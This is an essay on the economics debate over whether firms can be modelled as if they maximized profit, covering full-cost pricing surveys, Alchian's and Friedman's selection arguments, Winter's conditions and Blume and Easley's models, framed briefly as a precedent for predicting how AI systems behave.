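# As-if rationality in economics as a precedent for predicting AI behavior

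## What it means to predict behavior as if agents were rational

An as-if model predicts behavior by treating agents as ideal maximizers, without claiming that they reason that way. Economists build such models of firms, households and investors. The textbook firm, for example, is a single decision-maker that knows its costs and customers and chooses the most profitable action available. Economists concede that real firms have departments, habits and bad data. But they have kept the model, arguing that factors outside the individual, such as competition, limited budgets or market rules, can push prices and quantities close to where ideal agents would put them.

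AI systems are also selected for results. Developers train a system by strengthening whatever behavior scores well, users drop the systems that serve them badly, and some systems trade with one another. This raises the similar question of whether we can predict what AI systems will do from a model of an ideally rational agent, without knowing how they work inside.

### Profit maximization and the marginal rule

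Profit is revenue minus cost, and profit maximization means choosing the available action with the highest expected profit. A firm deciding how much to produce can compare marginal revenue, the revenue from one more unit, with marginal cost, the added cost of making it. Another unit raises profit when marginal revenue is greater than marginal cost and lowers profit when it is less, so the best output is where the two are equal.

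For example, a workshop might make tables that each cost $50 in wood and labor. To sell more tables per day, the owner has to lower the price of all of them.

| Tables per day | Price | Revenue | Marginal revenue | Marginal cost | Profit before rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $90 | $180 | $80 | $50 | $80 |
| 3 | $80 | $240 | $60 | $50 | $90 |
| 4 | $70 | $280 | $40 | $50 | $80 |

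The third table adds $60 and costs $50, so it is worth making. The fourth adds only $40. Rent doesn't affect the decision. If the workshop pays $30 a day in rent, every figure in the last column falls by $30 and three tables is still the best choice.

The economist Joan Robinson, whose 1933 work set the standard that later critics attacked, expressed the rule for a firm with some power over its price as (P − MC)/P = 1/e, where P is the price, MC is the marginal cost, and e is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by one percent. At $80, the workshop would lose about 2.67 percent of its sales for each one percent increase in price. The price satisfies the formula, because 1/2.67 and (80 − 50)/80 are both about 0.375. An owner would have to know e to apply the formula, and one can ask owners whether they know it or anything like it.

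### The dispute over how firms set prices

In 1939, two Oxford economists, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, published a paper based on interviews with 38 firms, most of which set prices with little regard to marginal cost or marginal revenue. According to Mongin (1997), in *The Marginalist Controversy*, the typical company estimated its average cost at some "normal" level of output, fixed costs included, and added a percentage. Hall and Hitch called this full-cost pricing. In passages of the paper reprinted in a blog post, *Hall and Hitch on Marginal Cost and Price* (2013), they report that most informants were vague about elasticity, and that many, perhaps most, made no effort to estimate it or marginal cost. The majority of those who did thought the figures were of little use for setting a price. John Maynard Keynes remarked in the same year that businessmen, told that they ought to price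 by marginal cost, replied that anyone who tried it would soon be bankrupt.

The owner of the table workshop makes three tables a day, pays $30 in rent, and has a full cost of $60 per table. If he habitually adds a third to that cost, he charges $80, which happens to be the most profitable price. If the rent doubles, the full cost rises to $70 and the same markup gives a price of about $93, although the most profitable price is still $80. Hall and Hitch held that a rule of thumb like this could maximize profit only by accident.

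Hall and Hitch were less consistent when they explained why prices had barely fallen in the depression of the 1930s. They supposed that rivals ignore a firm's price rise, so that it loses many customers, but match a price cut, so that it gains few. The firm then does best to leave its price alone. Mongin points out that this argument works only if the firm maximizes profit and has a view of its demand, which they had just denied.

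The American economist Richard Lester studied how firms respond to higher wages. A minimum wage introduced around 1940 had raised relative labor costs in the southern United States, yet employment in some of the affected industries grew more in the South than in the North. Lester sent companies a questionnaire asking how they reacted when their relative costs rose. They most often answered that they improved efficiency, followed by adding labor-saving equipment, increasing sales effort, changing price or quality, and lastly cutting output and employment, which is the only one of these responses that the simple competitive model predicts. The efficiency answer is also awkward for the model because a firm that finds savings only after wages rise was passing up profit before.

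Fritz Machlup answered both attacks in 1946 with three arguments of unequal strength. He first objected that questionnaires reach unrepresentative samples, that researchers can steer the answers without noticing, and that businessmen and economists use the same words differently. These were fair objections to a study of 38 firms. They have less force against Altomonte (2015), which drew on a survey of more than 14,000 European firms and found that roughly 75 percent of those that set their own prices add a markup to total cost, while 25 percent add it to variable or marginal cost. Sampling error is unlikely to explain that result, though the survey still records only what managers say.

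Machlup also argued that the surveys had refuted only the simplest textbook case, short-run maximization under perfect competition, and that almost any other economic model could fit the answers. Firms might use full-cost pricing to keep a cartel together or to estimate how customers will respond. Some later evidence supported him. At a conference in 1953, the economist Richard Heflebower showed that margins over full cost had moved with the business cycle, as they would if firms took demand into account. Most American economists then considered the matter settled in favor of profit maximization, and most of their British colleagues had followed by about 1955. Mongin is rightly unimpressed. Robinson's formula specifies exactly how margins should vary with demand, but Heflebower did not test it and was content to show that they varied. The theory was also hard to refute because its defenders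 could choose which version to apply after seeing the data.

The third argument has lasted longest. Machlup compared the theory of the firm to a theory of how drivers overtake. The driver in the theory estimates the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, then works out whether he can accelerate in time. A real driver sizes up the road and goes. Twenty years later, *Theories of the Firm* (Machlup 1967) used the comparison to show what such a theory can and cannot predict. If fog comes down on a wet road, the theory implies that traffic will slow and accidents will become more frequent. It does not predict how fast traffic will move or whether a particular driver will slow down, though at best it offers a presumption that he will. Similarly, price theory can predict how the price of cotton textiles will respond to higher wages, but not what one corporation will charge. The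 firm in the model is "only a theoretical link" between a change in conditions and a change in prices.

This defense works only where there are many firms. Machlup said that with few cars on the road there may be no accident and no drop in speed, since the few drivers may all be good and confident. For an industry with a handful of large firms, he thought the profit-maximizing reactor would be inadequate and economists would have to study the actual motives of the people in charge. The defense also does not answer Lester's objection, because the growth of employment in the South was an observed change in a total after a change in conditions, which is the kind of result Machlup said the theory was for.

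### Three claims that writers run together

Much of the heat came from people defending or attacking different propositions under one name. There are three of them:

- The individual claim: each firm or trader chooses the action with the highest expected profit.
- The survivor claim: the firms or traders that remain after competition behave like maximizers, whether or not they meant to.
- The aggregate claim: the prices and quantities of the whole market match the model's prediction.

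Hall and Hitch's interviews bear on the individual claim, and Lester's employment figures on the aggregate one. Machlup's example of the driver lets him give up the individual claim and keep the aggregate one, but he had not kept the two separate himself. In 1967 he apologized for a sentence in his 1946 article which implied that the theory explains the decisions of real businessmen. Armen Alchian, who was teaching the exchange between Lester and Machlup to a class, took Machlup to be arguing that businessmen do make the calculations. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) reports that Alchian later called both men's positions irrelevant. Alchian's answer in 1950 was the survivor claim, and Milton Friedman's 1953 essay made the irrelevance of realistic assumptions into a general doctrine.

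The aggregate claim can be true even when the individual claim is false. Suppose that a thousand firms employ 100 people each, that wages rise, and that the most profitable response for every firm is to cut two jobs. The model predicts that total employment will fall from 100,000 to 98,000. Suppose instead that 600 firms do nothing, 300 panic and cut ten jobs each, and 100 misread the situation and hire ten more people each. The firms cut 3,000 jobs and add 1,000, so total employment still falls to 98,000. The prediction is exactly right, although no firm chose the most profitable response and none went out of business.

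I chose those numbers so that the mistakes would balance, but mistakes don't have to balance. If just 100 firms had become frightened, employment would not have changed, and the model's prediction would have been wrong. So we cannot assume that many poor reasoners will together behave like an ideal one just because it is possible. Some mechanism has to keep the total near the predicted value, and we have to know when it operates.

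A weaker version of the aggregate claim, that the model predicts only the direction of a price change, is easier to satisfy. If wood becomes more expensive and the cost of a table rises from $50 to $60, the workshop's most profitable price rises from $80 to $85. The owner who adds a third to full cost, with the rent back at $30 a day, raises the price to about $93. The model therefore predicts the direction correctly but not the size. Machlup claimed only that it predicts direction. But the size can matter, and full-cost pricing seems to affect it. In data on American industries, Altomonte found that output prices followed the prices of variable inputs less closely where fixed costs were likely to be more important. Firms that mark up total cost would produce this pattern, because where fixed costs are larger, a given percentage change in the price of materials changes total cost by a smaller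 percentage.

A model can be right that each firm acts as if it were rational and still be wrong about the market as a whole. If firms maximize profit by forming a cartel, for example, a model that assumes competition will predict the wrong price.

### A market with six traders

Checking the aggregate claim requires a case in which the ideal outcome is known. One such case has three buyers who each want one unit of a good and three sellers who each have one unit to sell. The buyers' values, meaning the most each would pay, are 10, 7 and 4. The sellers' costs of supplying the good, which are also the least each would accept, are 2, 5 and 8.

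| Price | Units buyers want | Units sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |

Competitive equilibrium is the price and quantity at which buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer. Here it is two trades at a price between 5 and 7. At 4.5, two buyers compete for one unit and have reason to bid more, while at 7.5, two sellers compete for one buyer and have reason to ask less.

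The surplus from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The price doesn't affect the surplus, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. It only determines how they divide the gain. In equilibrium, the buyers with values of 10 and 7 trade with the sellers whose costs are 2 and 5, for a total surplus of 17 − 7 = 10, the maximum possible. Allocative efficiency is the surplus that traders achieve as a share of this maximum.

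An outside observer who can see all six numbers can calculate the equilibrium. Each trader sees only their own number and needs some procedure for finding someone to trade with. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. Economists have run such auctions with human traders and with programs that bid at random.

Voluntary trade does not by itself lead to the equilibrium. Suppose the buyer with a value of 10 trades with the seller with a cost of 8 at a price of 9. The buyer with a value of 7 then trades with the seller with a cost of 5 at 6, and the buyer with a value of 4 trades with the seller with a cost of 2 at 3. Everyone gains, and there are three trades instead of the equilibrium's two, but each produces a surplus of only 2. The total surplus is 6, and efficiency is 60 percent, because the highest-cost seller and the lowest-value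 buyer trade when in equilibrium they would not.

A market can also reach full efficiency at the wrong prices. Suppose the buyer who values the good at 10 pays 8 to the seller whose cost is 5, and the buyer who values it at 7 pays 3 to the seller whose cost is 2. Each trade has a surplus of 5, for a total of 10 and an efficiency of 100 percent, although neither price is between 5 and 7. The ideal model predicts this market's efficiency perfectly but not its prices, so an observer who checked only one of the two would judge the model differently depending on which one it was.

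## The argument that competition leaves only firms that act like profit maximizers

The traders in that market can bargain badly and still come back the next day, but a firm that keeps losing money has to close. Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that economists can therefore keep many of their predictions even if no owner maximizes profit. Friedman used the same fact in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the hypothesis that firms behave like profit maximizers. Alchian's argument supports predictions about which way an industry will change, while Friedman wanted to predict where it will end up, though economists often treat the two arguments as one.

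### Why "maximize profit" gives no guidance under uncertainty

Alchian began by arguing, with credit to the economist Gerhard Tintner, that an owner who cannot foresee the future, or cannot solve a problem with so many variables, faces a range of possible profits for each action, and that these ranges overlap. Suppose the table workshop can keep making plain tables, which will earn between $30 and $50 a day, or switch to a fashionable design, which has an even chance of earning $160 a day or losing $60. Telling the owner to choose the more profitable option doesn't help, because either could turn out to be more profitable.

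The owner could compare average profits instead. The new design has an expected profit of $50, against about $40 for the plain tables, so a maximizer of expected profit would switch. Alchian objected that this comparison ignores how widely the results vary. He overstated his case when he called maximization meaningless as a guide, since an owner who knew the odds could follow the rule. But owners rarely know the odds, and following the rule can ruin them. If the workshop has only a month's savings, switching gives it an even chance of closing. Friedman conceded that nobody can deliberately maximize realized profit in advance, and he restated the hypothesis in terms of expected returns.

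### Survival by realized profit, including by luck

A firm survives if it makes a profit, whatever reasoning or accident produced it. To make one, Alchian said, it has to be better than its actual competitors, not a hypothetical perfect one, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. He added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the careful.

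He asked readers to imagine thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which one can predict that all the traffic will soon be on that road, because everyone else will have run out of gas. Observers may call the remaining travelers wise, although they were only lucky. If the gasoline supplies move to another road, some of the stranded travelers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed course.

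The economist in this story needs to know where the gasoline is, and there have to be enough travelers that someone takes a road that has it. He doesn't need a theory of how people choose roads. But he cannot conclude that the busy road is the best one, because a shorter road that also had gasoline would stay empty if nobody happened to take it.

Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once its players have won equally many tosses. According to Alchian, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years, if the players left the game to their heirs. The chance that a pair has not drawn level within 2n tosses is roughly 1/√(πn), which gives about 80 pairs after ten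 years and 8 after a thousand. His figures are a little high, but the number does fall about that slowly. Anyone who met one of the last pairs could easily mistake the leader's luck for skill.

A company's survival for a hundred years is therefore weak evidence of good management until we know how many companies started out with it. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, draw a stronger conclusion from survival. They suggest that bureaucracy and conservatism in profitable firms may restrain employees' biases, and that the persistence of these traits is strong evidence for this view. The traits may well be useful, but on Alchian's argument their persistence alone is no reason to think so, because a profitable firm can keep a habit that lowers its profits as long as its rivals do no better.

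### Imitation and trial and error

Alchian first assumed that firms had no foresight, to see how much selection could explain alone, and then added some back. Owners who can't calculate the best action copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He thought conventional markups, standard accounting ratios and the practice of following another firm's price began this way. On this account, firms use the full-cost pricing that Hall and Hitch found because it once worked for some firm. Copying also protects an owner from blame, because people forgive a mistake more easily if he made it in the usual way. Imitation can also produce new methods, because some firms copy badly and happen on something better, which others then copy.

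A firm can follow a rule and still not get the result it intended. An owner can set a price a third above average cost, but his customers determine whether he sells enough to cover his costs. Alchian likened relying on such a markup to trying to control a car's speed by moving the speedometer needle.

An owner can also experiment, but this leads him to maximum profit only if he can tell whether each trial did better than the alternatives would have, and if every step is an improvement. In Alchian's example, a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to go down first. The workshop owner who charges $93 could reach $80 through small price cuts, as long as rent, the price of wood and customers' tastes stay the same. He could not discover this way that he should scrap his tools and make chairs. And if the price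 of wood and the fashion in tables both change between trials, he cannot tell whether a price cut helped, only whether he is still in business.

### Predicting a direction and predicting an optimum

Alchian's main example of a prediction concerned the effect of higher wages. Even if every owner truthfully tells a researcher that he does not adjust his workforce when wages rise, firms that use less labor relative to capital will have lower costs than the others, and more of them will survive.

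For example, an industry might consist of furniture factories that each sell a day's output for $1,180. Half use the labor-heavy method in the table below, half use the mixed method, and none has tried the machine-heavy method.

| Method | Workers | Equipment per day | Total cost at a wage of $100 | Total cost at a wage of $110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-heavy | 10 | $100 | $1,100 | $1,200 |
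| Mixed | 6 | $500 | $1,100 | $1,160 |
| Machine-heavy | 4 | $705 | $1,105 | $1,145 |

At the lower wage, both kinds of factory earn $80 a day and the average factory has eight workers. When the wage rises to $110, the labor-heavy factories lose $20 a day and eventually close. The average falls to six, although no owner has hired or fired anyone in response to the wage. A model of ideal maximizers predicts a larger fall, to four workers, because the machine-heavy method is now the cheapest.

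Even the direction depends on conditions. If every factory had used the labor-heavy method, all of them would have lost money, and none would have been better placed to survive. The labor-heavy factories might also have better managers. If these saved them $50 a day, their cost at the higher wage would be $1,150, and the wage rise would have cut their lead over the mixed factories from $50 to $10 without reversing it. Alchian allowed for this by saying that firms with less labor have an advantage only "to that extent", so the safe prediction is that labor-heavy firms will do worse than they would have done at the old wage.

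Alchian concluded that questionnaires of the kind used until then could not settle whether marginal analysis works. This answers Lester's survey of employers, but not his figures on employment in the South, which measured results rather than owners' statements. Friedman acknowledged in a footnote that Lester had offered evidence about results, and that George Stigler's was the only other paper in the exchange to mention it.

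### A statistical argument in biological language

In his 1950 paper, Alchian called imitation, innovation and positive profits the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection, and evolutionary economists later claimed the paper as a founding text. Levallois finds that its argument was mainly statistical and only secondarily biological. Alchian had trained in statistics, and in the late 1940s he worked at RAND, a research organization serving the US Air Force, where he tested formulas for predicting how much labor each successive airplane would take to build. For a run of 1,000 planes, the predictions were off by 25 percent on average. He concluded that nobody could choose rationally between two programs if the difference between them was smaller than the likely error. In the 1950 paper he likewise defined uncertainty as overlapping ranges of outcomes. Alchian said that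 he had added the biology because readers of a draft thought it would help. When the economist Edith Penrose attacked the comparison, he replied that the theory did not depend on it.

His other comparison was with statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the pressure of a gas without predicting the path of any molecule. Similarly, an economist can predict the average number of workers in a factory without knowing what any one owner will do. Levallois shows that the biology also reached Alchian through statistics, in the work of Ronald Fisher, who described natural selection as using up the differences in fitness within a population and stopping when none remain.

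Levallois also overstates Alchian's claim by taking him to say that an industry will in time consist only of maximizing firms. Alchian wrote that what counts is the actions people actually try, and that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on the action that perfect foresight would have chosen. Among the furniture factories, selection stops at the mixed method because that is the best method any of them uses.

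### How strong competition has to be

Enke (1951) argued in *On maximizing profits* that if firms compete actively for long enough, only those that have come close to the best policy, through skill or luck, will survive. An economist can then predict the behavior of the whole group as if every firm knew how to maximize profits. Isolated monopolies do not face this pressure.

For this to happen in the furniture industry, someone first has to try the machine-heavy method. Factories that use it then have to expand until their extra output pushes the price of a day's production below $1,160, the cost of the mixed method. If they stop expanding when the price is $1,165, perhaps because they can't borrow more, the mixed factories earn $5 a day and can stay in business indefinitely. Wages also have to stay at $110, or a different method may become the best before the process is complete.

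Alchian had rejected this shortcut the year before. He thought that equating positive profit with maximum profit under perfect competition concealed an important difference behind a very implausible assumption.

### Friedman's use of selection

Friedman had refereed Alchian's paper for the *Journal of Political Economy*, but he wanted to defend the maximization hypothesis itself. One of his examples was an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the formulas for the best angles and could work them out instantly. Nobody believes that he does these calculations, but he would not be an expert if he could not get much the same results some other way.

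The leaves on a tree were another example. They are arranged as if each leaf sought the most sunlight it could get, given the position of its neighbors. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, and that the difference shrinks or disappears when something shades that side. Leaves grow more thickly where there is more sun, without calculating anything.

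Friedman hypothesized that firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and had set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue. He thought an owner's statement that he prices at average cost was no more a relevant test of this than a billiard player's statement that he "just figures it out" is a test of a hypothesis about his shots. He trusted the hypothesis partly because of selection. A firm may act from habit or by chance, but if its behavior happens to match what an informed profit maximizer would do, it will prosper and expand. Otherwise, it will tend to lose resources and will need outside money to continue. He argued that one could therefore accept the hypothesis largely because it sums up the conditions for survival.

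Alchian described different conditions. After the wage rise, the mixed factories earn $20 a day and need no outside money, even though they use a method that a maximizer would abandon. Friedman's conclusion would follow if competition were as strong as Enke required, but Friedman did not show that it usually is. His example of the billiard player makes the conclusion seem better supported than it is. The player takes thousands of shots on almost identical tables and sees at once where each ball goes. Those conditions are nearly ideal for learning by trial and error, whereas a factory owner may decide only once whether to build a second factory.

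The economist Neil Kay argued in 1995 that Friedman had departed significantly from Alchian. Levallois thinks this needs qualifying, because he finds a fixed final equilibrium in Alchian's argument too. Alchian's 1950 paper supports Kay's reading. Alchian remarked in a footnote that readers could, if they preferred, take his argument as a reason why models based on certainty predict well, but he immediately reminded them of the dangers.

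### The dispute over unrealistic assumptions

Friedman also argued more generally that a theory should be judged by whether it correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. For example, the formula s = ½gt² gives the distance an object falls through a vacuum in t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. It works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, although the air pressure is about 15 pounds per square inch in both cases. To find out where the formula works, one has to compare the predicted fall with the actual one. Measuring the pressure would not show this. Friedman added that, in general, the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are.

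The philosopher Ernest Nagel answered in 1963 that an assumption can be "unrealistic" because it leaves something out, because it is false, or because it describes an ideal case, such as a frictionless surface, that never occurs in pure form. Every theory leaves things out, so omission alone is no objection, but that does not excuse a false assumption. Friedman confused omission with falsehood when he said that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the color of the traders' eyes. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, points out that a theory can omit eye color without saying anything false, but a theory that says traders maximize is false if they do not. According to Picchio, in *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered*, Nagel's comments also led to the usual reading of Friedman as an instrumentalist, someone who treats theories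 as tools for prediction and not as true descriptions.

Musgrave (1981), in *'Unreal Assumptions' in Economic Theory*, divided assumptions by their purpose:

- A negligibility assumption states that some factor has too small an effect to matter, as with air resistance on the ball.
- A domain assumption states where the theory applies, for example only in a vacuum.
- A heuristic assumption simplifies the theory while someone is developing it.

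He argued that Friedman's dictum is false for every type of assumption. A negligibility assumption is useful only if the effect it ignores is small. If a domain assumption is rarely true, the theory rarely applies. A heuristic assumption is a convenience, and making it less realistic does not make it more convenient.

Musgrave also suspected that assumptions change type under criticism without anyone noticing. An economist might start by claiming that departures from maximization have little effect on prices. When shown a counterexample, he says the theory covers only industries in which firms maximize. When shown evidence that there are few such industries, he says maximization was only a first approximation. He has weakened his claim twice while still using the same words, "firms maximize profit".

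The best defense of Friedman relies only on the claim about negligibility. Mäki, building on Musgrave, rephrases false assumptions as statements that can be true, such as that firms' departures from maximization make no important difference to the result the economist wants to predict. Economists can test this statement as Friedman recommended, by comparing predictions with what happens. Whether it holds depends on the purpose. In the furniture industry, the departures are negligible for predicting whether the average factory will employ fewer people after the wage rise, but not for predicting how many fewer. Hoyningen-Huene instead argues that the essay's strange remarks about unrealistic assumptions make sense in light of the sociologist Max Weber's ideal types, which are deliberately one-sided pictures of social life.

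The comparison with falling bodies still makes the economic case look better than it is. As Mäki notes, physicists who assume a vacuum set aside a minor force, air resistance, to study gravity. But economists who assume maximization are making a claim about the main force. If owners don't seek the highest profit and competition doesn't push them toward it, something else has to explain why the model's predictions succeed.

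Whether they do succeed was also in dispute. Friedman thought the hypothesis's long record of use without contradiction was even more important evidence than selection, but he admitted that this record was very hard to document. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg objected that Friedman was assuming what his critics doubted.

Another philosopher, Daniel Hausman, compared Friedman to someone buying a used car. The buyer cares only about how the car will drive, but a road test isn't the only useful evidence. Looking under the hood can help him judge how the car will run in conditions the test didn't cover. Picchio adds that Friedman himself looked under the hood in 1968, when he criticized the Phillips curve, a relation between inflation and unemployment. Models that used the curve appeared to predict well, at least in the short run, but Friedman attacked what they implied about people's expectations.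 By the standard of his 1953 essay, he would have had no reason to examine those implications. In 1957, the economist Tjalling Koopmans had similarly argued that if selection is the reason to believe in maximization, economists should study how selection works.

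## Conditions under which selection favors profit maximizers, and when it does not

Natural selection can change a species because offspring resemble their parents. Antelopes that outrun lions tend to have fast calves. If a calf's speed were unrelated to its parents' speed, lions would kill just as many antelopes, but the herd would never get faster. In Alchian's account, imitation plays the role of heredity, but he and Friedman said little about how reliably a firm repeats what worked.

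Penrose attacked biological analogies in economics in 1952. As Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she held that an analogy explains something only if the two series of events are similar enough that the explanation of one at least partly explains the other. By that standard, heredity is a poor analogy for imitation among firms, because a calf receives its parents' genes whether or not anyone understands them, while a manager who copies a rival sees only some of what the rival does. Penrose herself put more weight on motives. Businessmen deliberately seek profits, and she thought that a theory that ignored their intentions left out a main cause. Late in life she told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion of evolutionary explanations.

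A defender of Alchian can reply that selection among firms doesn't require offspring. Firms can last for decades and grow, so selection can work if each firm behaves much the same way from one year to the next. The maximization hypothesis is also more believable when owners want profits. But the argument now depends on firms keeping their habits, and that assumption needs evidence.

Koopmans wanted economists to build selection into their theories. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes him as writing that they should "postulate that basis itself" rather than the maximization that follows from it in certain circumstances. An economist who did this for the furniture factories would predict the smaller of the two falls in employment, and could add that the change will take as long as the labor-heavy factories can cover their losses.

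The maximizing model is easier to use because it requires only the cost of each possible method, not data on which method each factory uses. A defender can reasonably keep it wherever the two models agree, but economists then need to know where that is.

### Winter's four conditions

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, looked for the answer in simple formal models of an industry. Fifty years later, Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalled finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned. Four conditions matter most:

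- Each firm keeps its decision rule long enough for the results to affect its size.
- Firms that earn more grow more.
- The environment changes slowly compared with the speed of selection.
- At least one firm already uses a rule close to the best one.

The rule has to be stable for selection to work. Suppose the owners of a hundred table workshops toss a coin every morning to decide whether to charge $80 or $93. Those who charge $80 make more money that day and might buy another bench. But they toss again the next morning, so large workshops are no more likely than small ones to charge $80, and the average price stays around $86.50. Friedman treated habit and chance alike, as two things that might happen to produce the right behavior, but selection can favor an owner who hits on $80 by luck only if that owner keeps charging it.

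For selection to favor profit maximizers, they also have to use their profits to grow. An owner who sets the most profitable prices might spend his earnings on a house and keep making three tables a day, while a worse-run competitor expands with family money. The more profitable pricing rule then never spreads.

Even when both conditions hold, selection can be very slow. If well-run firms start with 1 percent of an industry's capital and grow by 5 percent a year while the others grow by 3 percent, they need about 240 years to hold half of the capital. If they grow by 13 percent a year instead, they need about 50 years. Both rates are too slow for an industry to catch up if its best method changes every twenty years.

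When conditions stay the same, selection cannot separate owners who calculate the best price from owners who charge it out of habit. If a table costs $50 to make and the best price is $80, an owner who calculates that price earns the same as one who charges $80 because his father did. If the cost rises to $60, the first raises his price to $85, while the second still charges $80 and earns about $2.50 a day less. Economists mostly want the profit-maximizing model to predict how firms respond to changes like this one, but selection in a steady market has only tested how firms behave when nothing changes.

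The furniture factories did not meet the last condition, since none of them maximized profits. As Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*, selection can favor profit maximizers only if some exist.

All four conditions can hold in an ordinary industry. In a city with hundreds of bakeries, for example, recipes and prices last for years, successful bakers open second shops, tastes change slowly, and somebody has tried almost everything. Friedman's argument is reasonable there, but it is much weaker for a new industry or for a decision that a firm makes only once. Winter thinks we could use a good theory of the firm to work out when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption. To find out how many industries resemble the bakeries, we need data on how much productivity differs between competing firms.

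### Routines as a substitute for genes

*An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) developed a theory of the first of these conditions, with the routine as its basic unit. A routine is an organization's settled way of doing something, such as scheduling a factory's machines or approving a bank loan. Routines persist because much of the knowledge in them is tacit, meaning that employees can use it but couldn't write it down. This persistence gives firms something like heredity. When results are poor, firms search for new routines, which Nelson and Winter compared to mutation because the outcome of a search is partly random.

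Routines are a good answer to the problem of heredity, but they also weaken Friedman's argument. Rivals find it hard to copy a routine that nobody can write down, so a good one spreads mainly when the firm that has it grows. A firm that cannot easily change its routines will also respond to new conditions less smoothly than a profit maximizer would.

Nelson and Winter also built a model in which the as-if hypothesis holds. Prices are fixed, every firm can use the same technology, and firms grow from their own profits. One rule is then the most profitable at all times, and the firms that follow it eventually dominate. But they saw that in a real market the ranking of rules by profitability may change with market conditions. A growing firm changes those conditions itself by selling more, which pushes its price down.

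### Firms that grow only from their own earnings

Blume and Easley let prices respond in the main model of their 2002 paper. Each firm has one owner and buys inputs with the money it kept from the previous period. It sells the output a period later, and the owner divides the revenue between personal spending and the next round of inputs. Nobody can borrow or invest in anyone else's firm. Nothing is random, and everyone foresees prices correctly.

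Which firms survive in this model depends on their returns and on how patient their owners are. Let r be what a firm gets back per dollar invested, and β the owner's discount factor, the weight he gives to consumption next period relative to consumption now. If firm h maximizes profits, firm k dies out beside it when the ratio

(β of k × r of k) / (β of h × r of h)

shrinks toward zero as it is multiplied over more and more periods. With equally patient owners, a firm that returns 1.05 per dollar will dwindle beside one that returns 1.08. But if the better firm's owner has a discount factor of 0.90 and the worse firm's owner has one of 0.95, the products are 0.972 and about 0.998, and the worse firm wins because its owner reinvests more.

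Friedman was right that, among equally patient owners, a maximizer drives out a firm with consistently lower returns, unless that firm is the only producer of some good. As a sole producer shrinks, the price of its good rises without limit, so the firm never disappears, however badly it is run.

The aggregate claim is weaker, because a market may never reach competitive equilibrium even when every firm maximizes profits. Suppose that one profit-maximizing firm turns a unit of input into 1 bicycle frame and 0.1 sets of wheels, while another turns it into 0.001 frames and 1 set of wheels. If people readily buy more of whichever good is cheaper, the two firms' shares of capital settle at the competitive equilibrium, but if people want frames and wheels in nearly fixed proportions, the shares may never settle. When the frame firm has too much capital, it makes too many frames, their price collapses,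 and it takes a large loss. The loss leaves the firm too small in the next period, so frames are scarce and it earns enough to grow too large again. This can happen even though the owner foresees the loss, because he can invest his savings only in his own firm.

Blume and Easley found that the equilibrium becomes unstable when the ratio of frames to wheels that people buy falls by less than about 0.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in the relative price of frames. If the ratio falls by 0.25 percent, the frame firm's equilibrium share of the capital is 53 percent. If the firm starts with a 50 percent share, their equations give it 61, 39, 84 and 36 percent over the next four periods. All the firms in this market maximize profits, but an economist who predicted its prices and quantities from that assumption would be wrong.

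In a second example, wasteful firms drive out efficient ones. The frame specialist is as before, and the wheel specialist makes 0.05 frames and 1 set of wheels per unit of input. There are also two less specialized firms. One makes 0.9 frames and 0.15 sets of wheels, and the other makes 0.3 frames and 0.7 sets. These two firms are wasteful because the specialists together can make more than either of them from the same input. For instance, putting 26 percent of a unit of input into the frame specialist and 74 percent into the wheel specialist yields 0.3 frames and 0.76 sets of wheels. Yet when people hardly substitute between the goods, only the two wasteful firms remain in the long run. A newcomer with the frame specialist's method loses everything, even if it starts with a third of the industry's capital.

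The likely reason is that returns compound, so large swings slow a firm's growth. Suppose frames sell for $2.40 and wheels for $0.40 in one year, and the prices reverse in the next. A specialist that makes one unit of either good per dollar turns $1 into $0.96 over the two years. A wasteful firm that makes only 0.4 units of each good per dollar earns a steady 12 percent a year and turns $1 into $1.25, even though a dollar split evenly between the two specialists would produce 0.5 units of each. Blume and Easley note that if the specialists merged and one owner divided the capital between them, they would drive the wasteful firms out.

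Both failures occur only when people use the goods together and owners cannot move their money. When buyers can easily substitute one good for another, the model produces the result Friedman would expect. Real investors would also sell their stakes in frame makers before a glut they could foresee, and Friedman had allowed for money from outside the firm.

### Outside investors

When Blume and Easley add a capital market in which everyone forecasts correctly, investors fund only the firms with the highest return, and the outcome is efficient from the start. This gives the selection argument little support, because no firm has to fail and the conclusion that firms behave rationally depends on assuming that investors do.

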